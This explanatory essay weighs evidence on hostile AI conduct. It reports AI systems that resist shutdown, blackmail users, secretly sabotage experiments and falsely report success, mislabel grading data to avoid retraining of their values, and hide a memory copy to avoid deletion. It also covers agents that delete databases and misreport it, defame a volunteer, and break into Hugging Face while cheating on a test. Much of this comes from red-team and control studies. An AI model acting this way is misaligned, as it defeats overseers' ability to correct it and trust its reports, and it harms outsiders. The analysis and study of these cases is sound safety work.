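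In the discussion under Google DeepMind's paper, a critic objected that this misses the main point, which is that the models behaved as instrumental convergence predicts. The theory doesn't require a survival drive, because an unfinished task is enough. The critic argued that a sentence in the instructions can stop one such behaviour, but nobody can list in advance every harmful step that might help with a task. The critic also expected longer and harder training to strengthen this kind of reasoning.

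One of the researchers replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model takes its goal from its instructions, people can also use those instructions to set limits that override the goal, and the model will probably understand the limits better as it improves. A model that carried its own goal from one job to the next would be much more dangerous, but the shutdown test gives no evidence of such a goal.

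The critic is right that the effect of clearer instructions doesn't refute instrumental convergence. Resistance disappeared when the unfinished task was removed, which if anything supports the theory. But Google DeepMind's result is relevant to how dangerous such behaviour is today. A model whose overriding goal was to finish its task should keep going even when a user says that something else matters more. Nearly all the models tested stopped instead, so they seem to put a clear instruction above the task. Grok 4 fits this explanation less well, because it needed an extraordinarily emphatic instruction before it mostly complied.

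Thorstad accepts that some future models will probably resist shutdown in some situations if nobody intervenes, but he doubts that they would do so where it would lead to a catastrophe. The maths test put no one in danger and was a single study of a single task. Once the researchers had asked for compliance, one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the remaining resistance. Someone could even read the results for the other twelve as evidence against widespread resistance. This seems fair for models with clear instructions. It is less reassuring for models whose instructions nobody has checked for conflicts, which are common in real use, because without the request the three most capable models resisted almost every time.

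### Lessons from the apes

Critics have also questioned the methods behind these tests. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compares them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". They collected many such anecdotes but rarely worked out how often an ape would sign an apt combination by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

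Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on AI scheming. Their example is GPT-4, which became famous for deceiving a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit by pretending to be blind. Accounts of the episode often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model.

They also think that a menacing story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert, then told it that another was better, nobody would be alarmed to see it waver between them. A model that wavers between finishing a list of problems and shutting down is in much the same position. Google DeepMind's results support this reading of the maths test. The reading fits the blackmail study less well, because nobody had told the models to threaten anyone. Telling them not to use personal information as leverage reduced the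 blackmail but didn't come close to eliminating it.

The criticism of the blackmail scenario itself is harder to answer. Its designers acknowledged that it put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways to reach its goal. In an ordinary office, an agent could ask a colleague, appeal to the board or complain, and Anthropic told Fortune that real deployments offer more such alternatives. The 96% rate was measured under conditions the designers chose, so it is very weak evidence of how often an agent would blackmail someone at work.

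A researcher who had worked on the study accepted much of this but defended its purpose. Estimating how often a model misbehaves requires good controls, but searching for failures requires them less, since a single failure refutes the claim that a model always behaves as its developer says. The complaint about missing controls also doesn't fit this study well, because the blackmail disappeared when the researchers removed the threat and the conflict. Palisade's researchers say they came across shutdown resistance on about their second attempt, so they didn't have to search long for a scenario that produced it.

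The two sides disagree most about how to describe the models' behaviour. LawAI, a legal research institute, reads the transcripts as showing something close to criminal intent, though it does not claim that the models have experiences. In one run, GPT-4.5 wrote of an "imminent threat of termination to my existence" before it planned to use the affair. Summerfield and colleagues object to talk of willingness and intention because a model can play many roles, just as an actor who orders a murder on stage reveals nothing about himself. The researcher who defended the blackmail study replied that role-playing is a reason to use such words. If the model is playing an assistant that has beliefs and wants things, people need to know what that assistant wants, because they have given it access to their email.

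An actor knows when the play is over, so the actor comparison fits poorly with the finding that Claude blackmailed much more often when it judged the situation to be real. Even so, a few striking sentences of written reasoning are poor evidence of motive, and automated scoring can also be wrong. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* reports a false alarm caused by a line of code in its own detector, an error noticed only by reading transcripts by hand. The experiments that changed one condition at a time mostly suggest that the model was motivated by its task, with some sign of self-preservation in the version where the replacement shared the model's goals.

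### Zero on the blackmail test

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test, mainly because of the training changes described earlier. Sonnet 4.5, released shortly before Haiku 4.5, had come close. It acted deceptively twice across about 52,000 prompts from a wider set of such scenarios. Earlier Claude models often called blackmail unethical and then concluded that it was justified, whereas Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely to respond that some actions are never acceptable.

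It was also much more likely to suspect a test. Haiku 4.5 suspected one so often that Anthropic chose not to publish the model's full results. In a system card passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it did not trust those results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency. Both models had also trained on invented dilemmas similar to the test, which makes a good score less impressive. Opus 4.5 also scored zero, without having trained on those dilemmas, and Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike Sonnet's training.

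Researchers can partly correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested by suppressing the internal activity that represents that suspicion. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic did this to Sonnet 4.5, the model's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%. In a broader set of tests, Anthropic found that even the worst-behaved of these altered versions of Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4. So suspicion explains only part of the improvement over earlier models, unless the method leaves much of the suspicion in place.

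### Other kinds of misconduct

Lynch and colleagues also looked for new failures by testing models from six developers in simulated workplaces. They found several, few of which had much to do with shutdown. In the first scenario, an agent at an AI company had to run an experiment that it believed would take away another model's ability to withdraw consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly, for example by reporting a success when the planned change had never taken effect. Most other models also interfered in some runs (Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20), but apart from one run by Kimi K2.6, they told the team what they had done.

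Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model's. Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. It therefore behaved no better when its output mentioned a test, unlike Claude in the blackmail test.

The researchers found a subtler kind of disobedience when they asked models to grade transcripts. In each transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's order, such as to maintain a system for watching citizens, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the researchers told the graders that the company would use transcripts with this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When they said instead that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used for this training, the rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8,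 it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

Only the stated consequence changed, so this is better evidence of motive than any confession. When the researchers added an option to decline, the Claude models mostly took it, but several still gave false labels, with Sonnet 4.6 doing so in 26.7% of cases. Models from other developers rarely gave false labels, although the transcripts featured refusals that Claude models may be especially inclined to defend. Most of the reasons the models wrote were about protecting people or good conduct. Some of Opus 4.8's reasons were about what training would do to "future versions of me". This is closer to self-defence, though it concerns the model's values rather than its survival.

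An AI that secretly undoes its operators' work is acting against them on purpose, so it is hostile even if its goal is to protect someone. The AI can be wrong about who needs protecting, and people can't correct a decision they don't know about.

Other misconduct came from too much obedience. In one scenario, the founder of a failing company wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records for him in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19 and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Opus 4.8 did so once and Sonnet 4.6 never. This is misuse rather than hostility, because the dishonest aim was the founder's. Some models also went too far in opposing him. In one run, GPT-5.5 first helped the founder, then found stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors from his laptop after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues think it should have refused to help any further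 and taken no other action.

These figures are not a ranking of the companies. The researchers kept adjusting each scenario until some model failed, so the models they used for this may look worse than the rest. With only 20 runs, a model that never misbehaved could still have a true rate of misbehaviour as high as 16%, by the researchers' statistical method.

The study's closest example of self-defence is a single case without a measured rate. A simulated agent running on Gemini had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator asked it to finish up, it wrote, "I can't risk being deleted", and saved a copy of its memory. After the operator told it to remove the copy, it secretly kept another. Unclear instructions explain this behaviour less well than they do in the maths test, because the agent had been told what to do about a shutdown and had no list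 of problems left to finish. The researchers had modelled the scenario on a real agent that published an attack on a software volunteer, so Gemini may have been playing the part of a rebellious machine, though its operator would still have believed that the copy was gone.

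## Has harm so far come from people, faults or the AI's own aims?

Most recorded harm involving AI comes from people who misuse it or from faults in the systems. But in a few well-documented cases in 2026, AI agents acted against people without anyone telling them to. Real events avoid one weakness of the shutdown tests, since no researcher wrote a scenario to provoke the behavior. However, investigators can't easily rerun them with one condition changed, and often know little about the system's instructions.

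### Sorting incidents by cause

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain the AI Risk Repository, a database that classifies risks by cause. According to MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, it records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Harm is intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal.

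In the imaginary office whose backups vanished, an employee who deleted them out of a grudge would be a human, intentional cause. An AI agent that mistook them for temporary files would be an AI, unintentional cause. An agent that deleted them to stop staff undoing its work would be an AI, intentional cause. This last group includes hostility but is slightly wider, since it also covers an AI that foresees some damage as a side effect, even though the damage doesn't serve its aims.

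*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,725 risks taken from 74 existing lists and frameworks. It covers risks that people have written about, some of which have never happened, and doesn't count actual events. If 40 of the frameworks mentioned deepfake fraud and one mentioned AI agents that collude, that would show which risks the writers had in mind, but not that fraud is 40 times as likely as collusion.

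Incident databases come closer to answering this question. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports, lists 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as unclear. The intention can be a person's or the AI's, and these totals don't separate the two, so the 42% classed as intentional is not the share in which AI meant to do harm. The totals also leave out many incidents, since the database's numbering has passed 1,690.

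According to MIT's *Incident timeline*, which covers the same database, the share of incidents caused intentionally rose between 2021 and 2025, as did the share involving fraud and targeted manipulation. The share due to a lack of ability or reliability fell, but that share can fall even if AI fails just as often. For example, if there were 60 failures and 40 frauds one year, then 60 failures and 90 frauds the next, failures would drop from 60% of the total to 40%.

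A language model assigns these causes, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small check of its classifications. Two experts read reports of ten incidents, and eight models classified the same ten. The models did well on cause, but ten incidents are too few to establish much about their accuracy. The experts often disagreed about how severe the harm was. The scheme allows only one answer to each question, so an incident with two causes is recorded under just one of them.

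News coverage has an even larger effect on the totals. The OECD's monitor has gathered about 18,700 AI incidents and hazards from news articles, roughly eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database. Such incidents and hazards have become a smaller share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention.

### People who used AI to do harm

The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) classed 27 as scams and impersonation and 25 as political influence, the two largest groups. Only 11 involved agents or cybersecurity. In one of the scams, criminals reportedly used a fake video of Canada's prime minister in a cryptocurrency fraud that targeted an elderly person in Ontario and involved nearly $1 million. In a case like this, the aim comes entirely from the criminal, who uses AI to make the video.

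Atherton warns against using the sizes of these groups to judge how often each kind of incident happens, and the political group shows why. After seeing reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched back through the local press for earlier cases. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political incidents concern Kosovo. A similar search in another country would probably have produced another cluster.

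Atherton lists several other political cases. Accounts linked to China reportedly used ChatGPT in covert campaigns about American AI policy, and Facebook pages run from Bangladesh reportedly shared AI-generated images attacking data centres. A former candidate for New York's city council allegedly used AI to invent endorsements and news reports.

The small group of reports on agents and cybersecurity includes several crimes. An attacker reportedly used AI to help break into a system on Amazon's cloud service for extortion, and a ransomware operation that relied on a language model reportedly targeted a live database. Google alleged that a group called Outsider Enterprise had used Google's Gemini model to create phishing sites for text-message scams. These reports are too few to show how fast such crime is growing.

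In all these cases people chose the purpose and the AI made it easier to pursue, as the misuse account predicts. Misuse may also be easier to record than other causes. A fraud victim has a reason to go to the police, whereas someone rejected for a job by a faulty system may never find out about the fault.

### Faults, and how companies explained them

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In its apology, xAI blamed a change to the instructions given to the model, which had been live for about 16 hours. The instructions told Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending people, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. When users wrote extremist posts, Grok matched their tone too. xAI said it had experimented to find the lines responsible and then removed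 them.

xAI has an interest in blaming a few lines of instructions, which it can delete, rather than the model itself. Still, its explanation is plausible, and experimenting with the instructions was the right way to look for a cause. Misuse may also have played a part, because some users were deliberately provoking Grok, and Musk complained that it had been too eager to please them. The posts sounded hateful, but nothing in xAI's account suggests that Grok was pursuing a plan against anybody.

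In the same month, Replit's agent deleted a live database while working for the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that it had panicked and that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating test databases from live ones and promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

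Both remedies treat the deletion as a design failure. The false statement about restoring the data is harder to classify. It would be deception if the agent knew it was false, but language models also make confident mistakes about software, and nobody has published evidence that shows which happened here.

Similar accidents have continued. One user asked Google's coding agent, Antigravity, to clear a cache, and it wiped a whole drive, including years of photographs. Another agent, Claude Code, destroyed a live system that held two and a half years of students' work. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected both cases while searching for AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, but concluded that poor understanding of instructions or consequences might explain them better. Many faults also follow from a bad decision by an employer or developer. *Who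 is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of privacy and ethical incidents, traces many to poor choices by organisations and failure to follow the law.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

The matplotlib case looks much more like hostility. Matplotlib is a free program for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain it. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change that would have made the program slightly faster. Shambaugh saw that an AI had written the change and rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). It had researched him before writing the post.

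The agent's anonymous operator came forward later that month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he apologised to Shambaugh and said he had neither asked for the post nor read it before it appeared. He called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to free software on its own. He ran the agent on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between several companies' models.

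The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. Shambaugh discussed it in a follow-up post, which the AI Incident Database lists as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The file described the agent as a kind of programming god and told it to hold strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues likewise found that the operator had not explicitly designed the agent to behave this way.

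If the operator is telling the truth, the agent was hostile, because it set out to damage Shambaugh's reputation after he rejected its code. Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision, and call the case a real-world warning sign. But an instruction not to back down strongly encourages a quarrel, and a model playing a proud, combative programmer might write such a post without expecting it to get the code accepted. There was also a design failure, since the operator let the agent publish under its own name without anyone checking.

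Everything known about the instructions comes from an anonymous man who has a reason to play down his part. If he secretly asked for the post, this was misuse. Running the agent many times with and without the line about not backing down would show how much that line affected the agent's behavior, but not whether he had sent other messages.

### One attack with several causes

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did far more damage, and investigators know much more about it. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test that required them to find and exploit a software weakness to recover a hidden answer, but many looked for the answers elsewhere. An outside review by METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly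 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

No human directed the attack. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company identifies several causes, most of them its own:

- During one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their environment, and training reinforced this.
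- None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, and the agents rarely gave up.
- OpenAI had not applied the safeguards that it uses for customers. In later tests, the standard instructions and software of ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems.
- Staff had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security incident in July didn't realise what this meant.

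The attack was still hostile. At least some agents recognised that they were breaking into another company's systems without permission, and went ahead because it might get them the answer. One of them hesitated, then treated the word "GO" from another agent as authorisation. Other agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI doesn't mention any threat to the agents that would make this self-defence, and the agents show no sign of malice.

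The attack didn't help the agents either. Most of them already had the correct answer through cheating, but they kept attacking a real company for days because they believed the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this.

It makes little sense to divide the blame for this attack into percentages of hostility and bad design, because one event can have several full causes, just as a fire needs both a spark and fuel. OpenAI thinks its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face if it had been running. Perhaps the attack would also not have happened if every task had been solvable.

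Misuse can also combine with a fault. In another of Shaffer Shane and colleagues' cases, a stranger manipulated an agent that controlled a stock of cryptocurrency. The stranger asked for only a small sum, but the agent showed poor judgement and handed over about $270,000, and the price of the currency fell by 60%.

### Counting lies and disobedience

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London made the first of two 2026 counts of deceptive or disobedient AI conduct in real use. They collected nearly 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI, contained a picture or a link to a chat, and used words suggesting deception or alarm. One language model narrowed these to 183,420, and a second scored each from 0 to 9 for evidence that an AI had acted covertly or against its user's wishes. A post could score 5 only if an ordinary mistake was the less plausible explanation.

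After merging duplicates, the researchers counted 698 incidents from the five months to 12 March 2026. In one, an agent kept deleting a user's emails after being told several times to stop. In another, an agent that had lost access to a chat service took over another agent's account and went on posting. A third agent was asked to start up a rival model, failed to do so, and pretended to be that model for seven hours. Some cases involved two AIs. In one of these, Gemini refused to transcribe a video until Claude Code presented the job as help for people with hearing problems.

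Most of the evidence was only moderately strong. Nearly three quarters of the incidents scored 5, one, the matplotlib case, scored 8, and none scored 9. Most of the harm was minor or easy to repair.

The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319, almost fivefold, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7 times. More talk about AI misconduct therefore can't easily explain the whole rise, but greater use of agents might. For example, if people gave agents 10 million jobs in the first month and 50 million in the last, the rate would be about 6.5 incidents per million jobs in both months. Nobody outside the companies knows how many jobs agents were given, so the count can't show whether agents have become more inclined to misbehave.

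The centre's Loss of Control Observatory has continued the count. A Chinese news report, Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives 306 incidents for July, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 for the year so far. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) describes them as reports of systems lying, ignoring instructions and escaping their users' control. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, which may have led people to report incidents they would otherwise have ignored.

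Companies hold far more evidence than the public does. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and reports that Anthropic has also had agents escape their test environments to cheat. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That figure is much larger than any public count, but these incidents are not yet confirmed cases of an AI acting against people.

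### "No AI has attacked us yet"

As far as anyone knows, no AI has tried to take over or kill large numbers of people. This is usually what people mean when they say that no AI has attacked anyone, though the literal claim has been false since July 2026. Some people infer from the record that hostile AI is a myth, but the record is weak evidence about more capable systems.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AIs far more capable than today's will be hostile by default. If they will be, the chance of seeing no takeover attempt so far might still have been 95%, because earlier systems were too weak to try. If they won't be, the chance might have been 99%. With these invented numbers, the lack of takeover attempts should lower the person's estimate only from 50% to 49%. It should lower the estimate much more if the systems had been able to take over and had chosen not to.

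Until recently, most AI systems could only answer questions, and a chatbot without tools can't delete a database, whatever it is trying to do. Even now, agents work mainly with code and data, where backups can often undo the damage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect the same tendencies to cause more severe harm once agents control more money and infrastructure.

The record is also bad at capturing hidden aims. Somebody has to notice misconduct before a database can include it, and successful sabotage can look like an ordinary bug. Many of the lies reported on X are there because a user caught the AI, so they can't show how often a lie succeeds. Even when people report an incident, they often leave out details such as the agent's instructions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reports are therefore not enough to explain why agents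 cause harm. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, thinks that our ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do.

A lack of recorded misconduct is not a sign of danger, since it fits a harmless AI as well as a very secretive one. If good and bad conduct both count as evidence of hostility, the idea can't be tested. Researchers can instead look where secret misconduct would leave traces. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went back through its models' written reasoning and found a rise in elaborate cheating during training that it had not acted on at the time. Finding nothing in such a search would be evidence of good behaviour, but only if the search would probably have found any misconduct.

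### What a few vivid cases can show

The matplotlib post and the agent that wouldn't stop deleting emails are not proof that AI in general is turning on people. When a technology is very widely used, extremely rare failures still produce a steady stream of stories. If agents did a billion jobs in a year and one in a million went wrong in a way that looked sinister, there would be 1,000 such stories, or nearly three a day. The matplotlib case was the highest-scoring incident from a search of millions of posts, so it is a poor guide to what a typical agent does.

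A striking case can still refute a claim that something never happens. The Hugging Face attack refutes the claims that AIs misbehave only in contrived experiments and that an agent will attack outsiders only if someone orders it to. It also shows why a low rate of failure may not be reassuring. The 700 agents shared their training, pooled what they found and talked one another out of their doubts, so their failures were not independent. A fault that rarely causes trouble in a single agent can affect hundreds of them at once.

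The causes of past incidents are more useful than the totals for predicting what future systems will do. Misunderstood instructions should cause harm in a smaller share of jobs as models improve. Cheating for marks might not become less common, since OpenAI reports that its models have cheated in more complex ways as they have become more capable. Misuse will probably grow as capable models become cheaper and easier to get. Hägele and colleagues' forecast of industrial accidents fits the wiped drive very well but not the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents worked towards the same end for days.

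The record of released products is also weak evidence of how the same models would behave without their safeguards, as the hundredfold difference in OpenAI's later tests suggests. Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend watching whether the share of incidents that look strategic, rather than mistaken, rises as models become more capable. A rise in that share would be a more informative warning than a rise in total incidents, which wider use alone could cause.

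## Should people plan for a hostile AI even if they doubt one will appear?

Someone who thinks a hostile AI is unlikely can still have good reason to prepare for one, just as people insure their houses against fire even though most of them never expect one. How much to prepare depends on how likely the disaster is, how bad it would be, and the benefits and drawbacks of each precaution. People who agree about the likelihood can therefore disagree about what to do.

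### A 2% chance against a 40% chance

Suppose, using invented numbers, that over the next few decades there is a 2% chance that a hostile AI does $10 trillion of damage and a 40% chance that criminals using AI do $100 billion of damage. Multiplying each chance by the damage gives an expected loss of $200 billion from the hostile AI, which is five times the $40 billion from the criminals, even though the criminal damage is twenty times as likely.

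That ranking depends on the size of the disaster. If a hostile AI did only $1 trillion of damage, its expected loss would fall to $20 billion, half the figure for crime. The two expected losses are equal if the damage is $2 trillion.

A precaution is worth only as much as it reduces the expected loss, so even a large expected loss doesn't justify every precaution. The table compares a programme that halves the chance of a hostile AI, at two possible prices, with one that halves the chance of the crime.

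| Programme | Expected loss avoided | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of a hostile AI, cheaply | $100 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Halve the chance of a hostile AI, expensively | $100 billion | $150 billion | −$50 billion |
| Halve the chance of the crime | $20 billion | $5 billion | $15 billion |

At the lower price, both programmes are worth funding, but a government with only a few billion dollars should start with crime, where each dollar avoids $4 of expected loss rather than $2. The result also depends on how much the AI programme reduces the risk. If it cut the chance of a hostile AI only from 2% to 1.8%, it would avoid $20 billion of expected loss and wouldn't be worth even $50 billion. This reduction is the hardest number to estimate, since nobody has a tested way to halve the chance.

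Nobody can put a sensible price on human extinction, and a large enough loss makes almost any precaution look worthwhile. If someone values what is at stake at $10 quadrillion, a one-in-a-million chance of losing it is an expected loss of $10 billion. The calculation therefore needs good reasons for the probability, and "nobody can rule it out" is a poor one. There is better evidence for hostile AI than that, because models have already deceived and attacked people to get higher scores, though none of those cases came close to a takeover.

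The calculation also leaves out whether people can learn from a failure and try again. Banks can improve their checks after a wave of fraud, but people might not get another attempt after a takeover. That is a reason to take some precautions before the evidence is complete.

### How likely do experts think it is?

The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, had 2,778 respondents. One question asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. But the question covers any route to disaster, including a dictator with obedient AI, so 5% is not an estimate of the chance that AI turns hostile.

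Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many questions were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. The extinction question above contains no such assumption. Still, roughly one in seven of the about 20,000 researchers invited replied, and they may have been unusually worried or interested. The choice of respondents can change the result a great deal. The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard answered a similar question, and their mean was 50.5%.

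The more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers causes in more detail. It surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Respondents most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The list has no category for takeover, and a cyberattack could come from a criminal or from an AI agent acting on its own.

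The same experts thought a much larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, was unlikely but far from negligible. If AI progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, they gave this a 1% chance of happening by 2050. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, they put the chance at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe that large.

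The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were much more pessimistic. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave no more than a one-in-four chance of their smaller kind of event by 2031. The risks surely overlap, and the panels may have counted different things as caused by AI, but such a wide gap is a reason not to base a plan on any single figure.

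Some surveys instead cover what people would do about the risk. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found that most of the national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported that second survey.

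### What worries the public more?

Few polls distinguish hostile AI from human misuse of AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did, and found in September that 52% of American adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The 52% don't necessarily dismiss hostile AI, since 73% of adults in the same poll were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

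However, people can worry about a disaster without expecting it to happen. The public rated a major AI disaster as much less likely than experts did, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can reasonably tell a pollster they are very concerned.

Most Americans also want AI to move more slowly. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Wording probably explains part of the range. The 77% comes from Quinnipiac, whose options were to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives people a reason to agree. CBS News offered no reason and got 55%. Only 12% in the CBS poll wanted development to stop, compared with 30% in Quinnipiac's. Opinion elsewhere may be more positive. Worldwide,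 the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026).

### Three years, or a longer adjustment?

Paul Christiano, who thought Soares was too certain that an AI takeover would kill everyone, still warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He considers this "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*.

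On a podcast released the following week, Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and higher if developers race ahead without precautions. A steady 10% a year would come to only 27% over three years, so a 50% risk over that period would require developers to race faster, the yearly risk to grow, or both. Christiano had recently joined the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, but said he was speaking for himself.

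One of Christiano's reasons is that training, as described earlier, rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. His example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid the evidence and set up a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and vouch for the code. Another reason is the speed of AI progress. Christiano cited hundreds of new mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three unless the industry slows down.

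Geoffrey Hinton, who introduced him, said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He compared human supervision of a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an adult, and said that nature has few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. The comparison shows why simply watching such a system might fail. But unlike the five-year-old, developers can choose how the system is trained and use other AI systems to check its work.

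Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to improve quickly, but think its effects will come more slowly, at the pace at which people and organisations adapt. A drug that AI designs in an afternoon still needs years of clinical trials. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. They argue that AI's strongest critics and its most enthusiastic executives often share the assumption that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. They want better institutions and more resilience (the ability to withstand harm and recover from it), with alignment as one defence among many, partly because they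 expect very capable models to remain widely available, so making a few companies' models safe would not be enough.

The mathematical results don't settle this disagreement, because a proof is the kind of work a computer can check. But breaking into a computer system is also easy to check, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't. The argument about slow adoption is weaker for attacks than for benefits, because a hospital has to decide to use an AI's new drug, but an attacker doesn't need its target's consent. Hugging Face never decided to let in OpenAI's agents. A hostile AI would still be limited physically, for example by its need for electricity and chips, and resilient institutions would add more obstacles. But if Christiano is right about the next three years, most institutions couldn't change in time.

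### What each account would have people do

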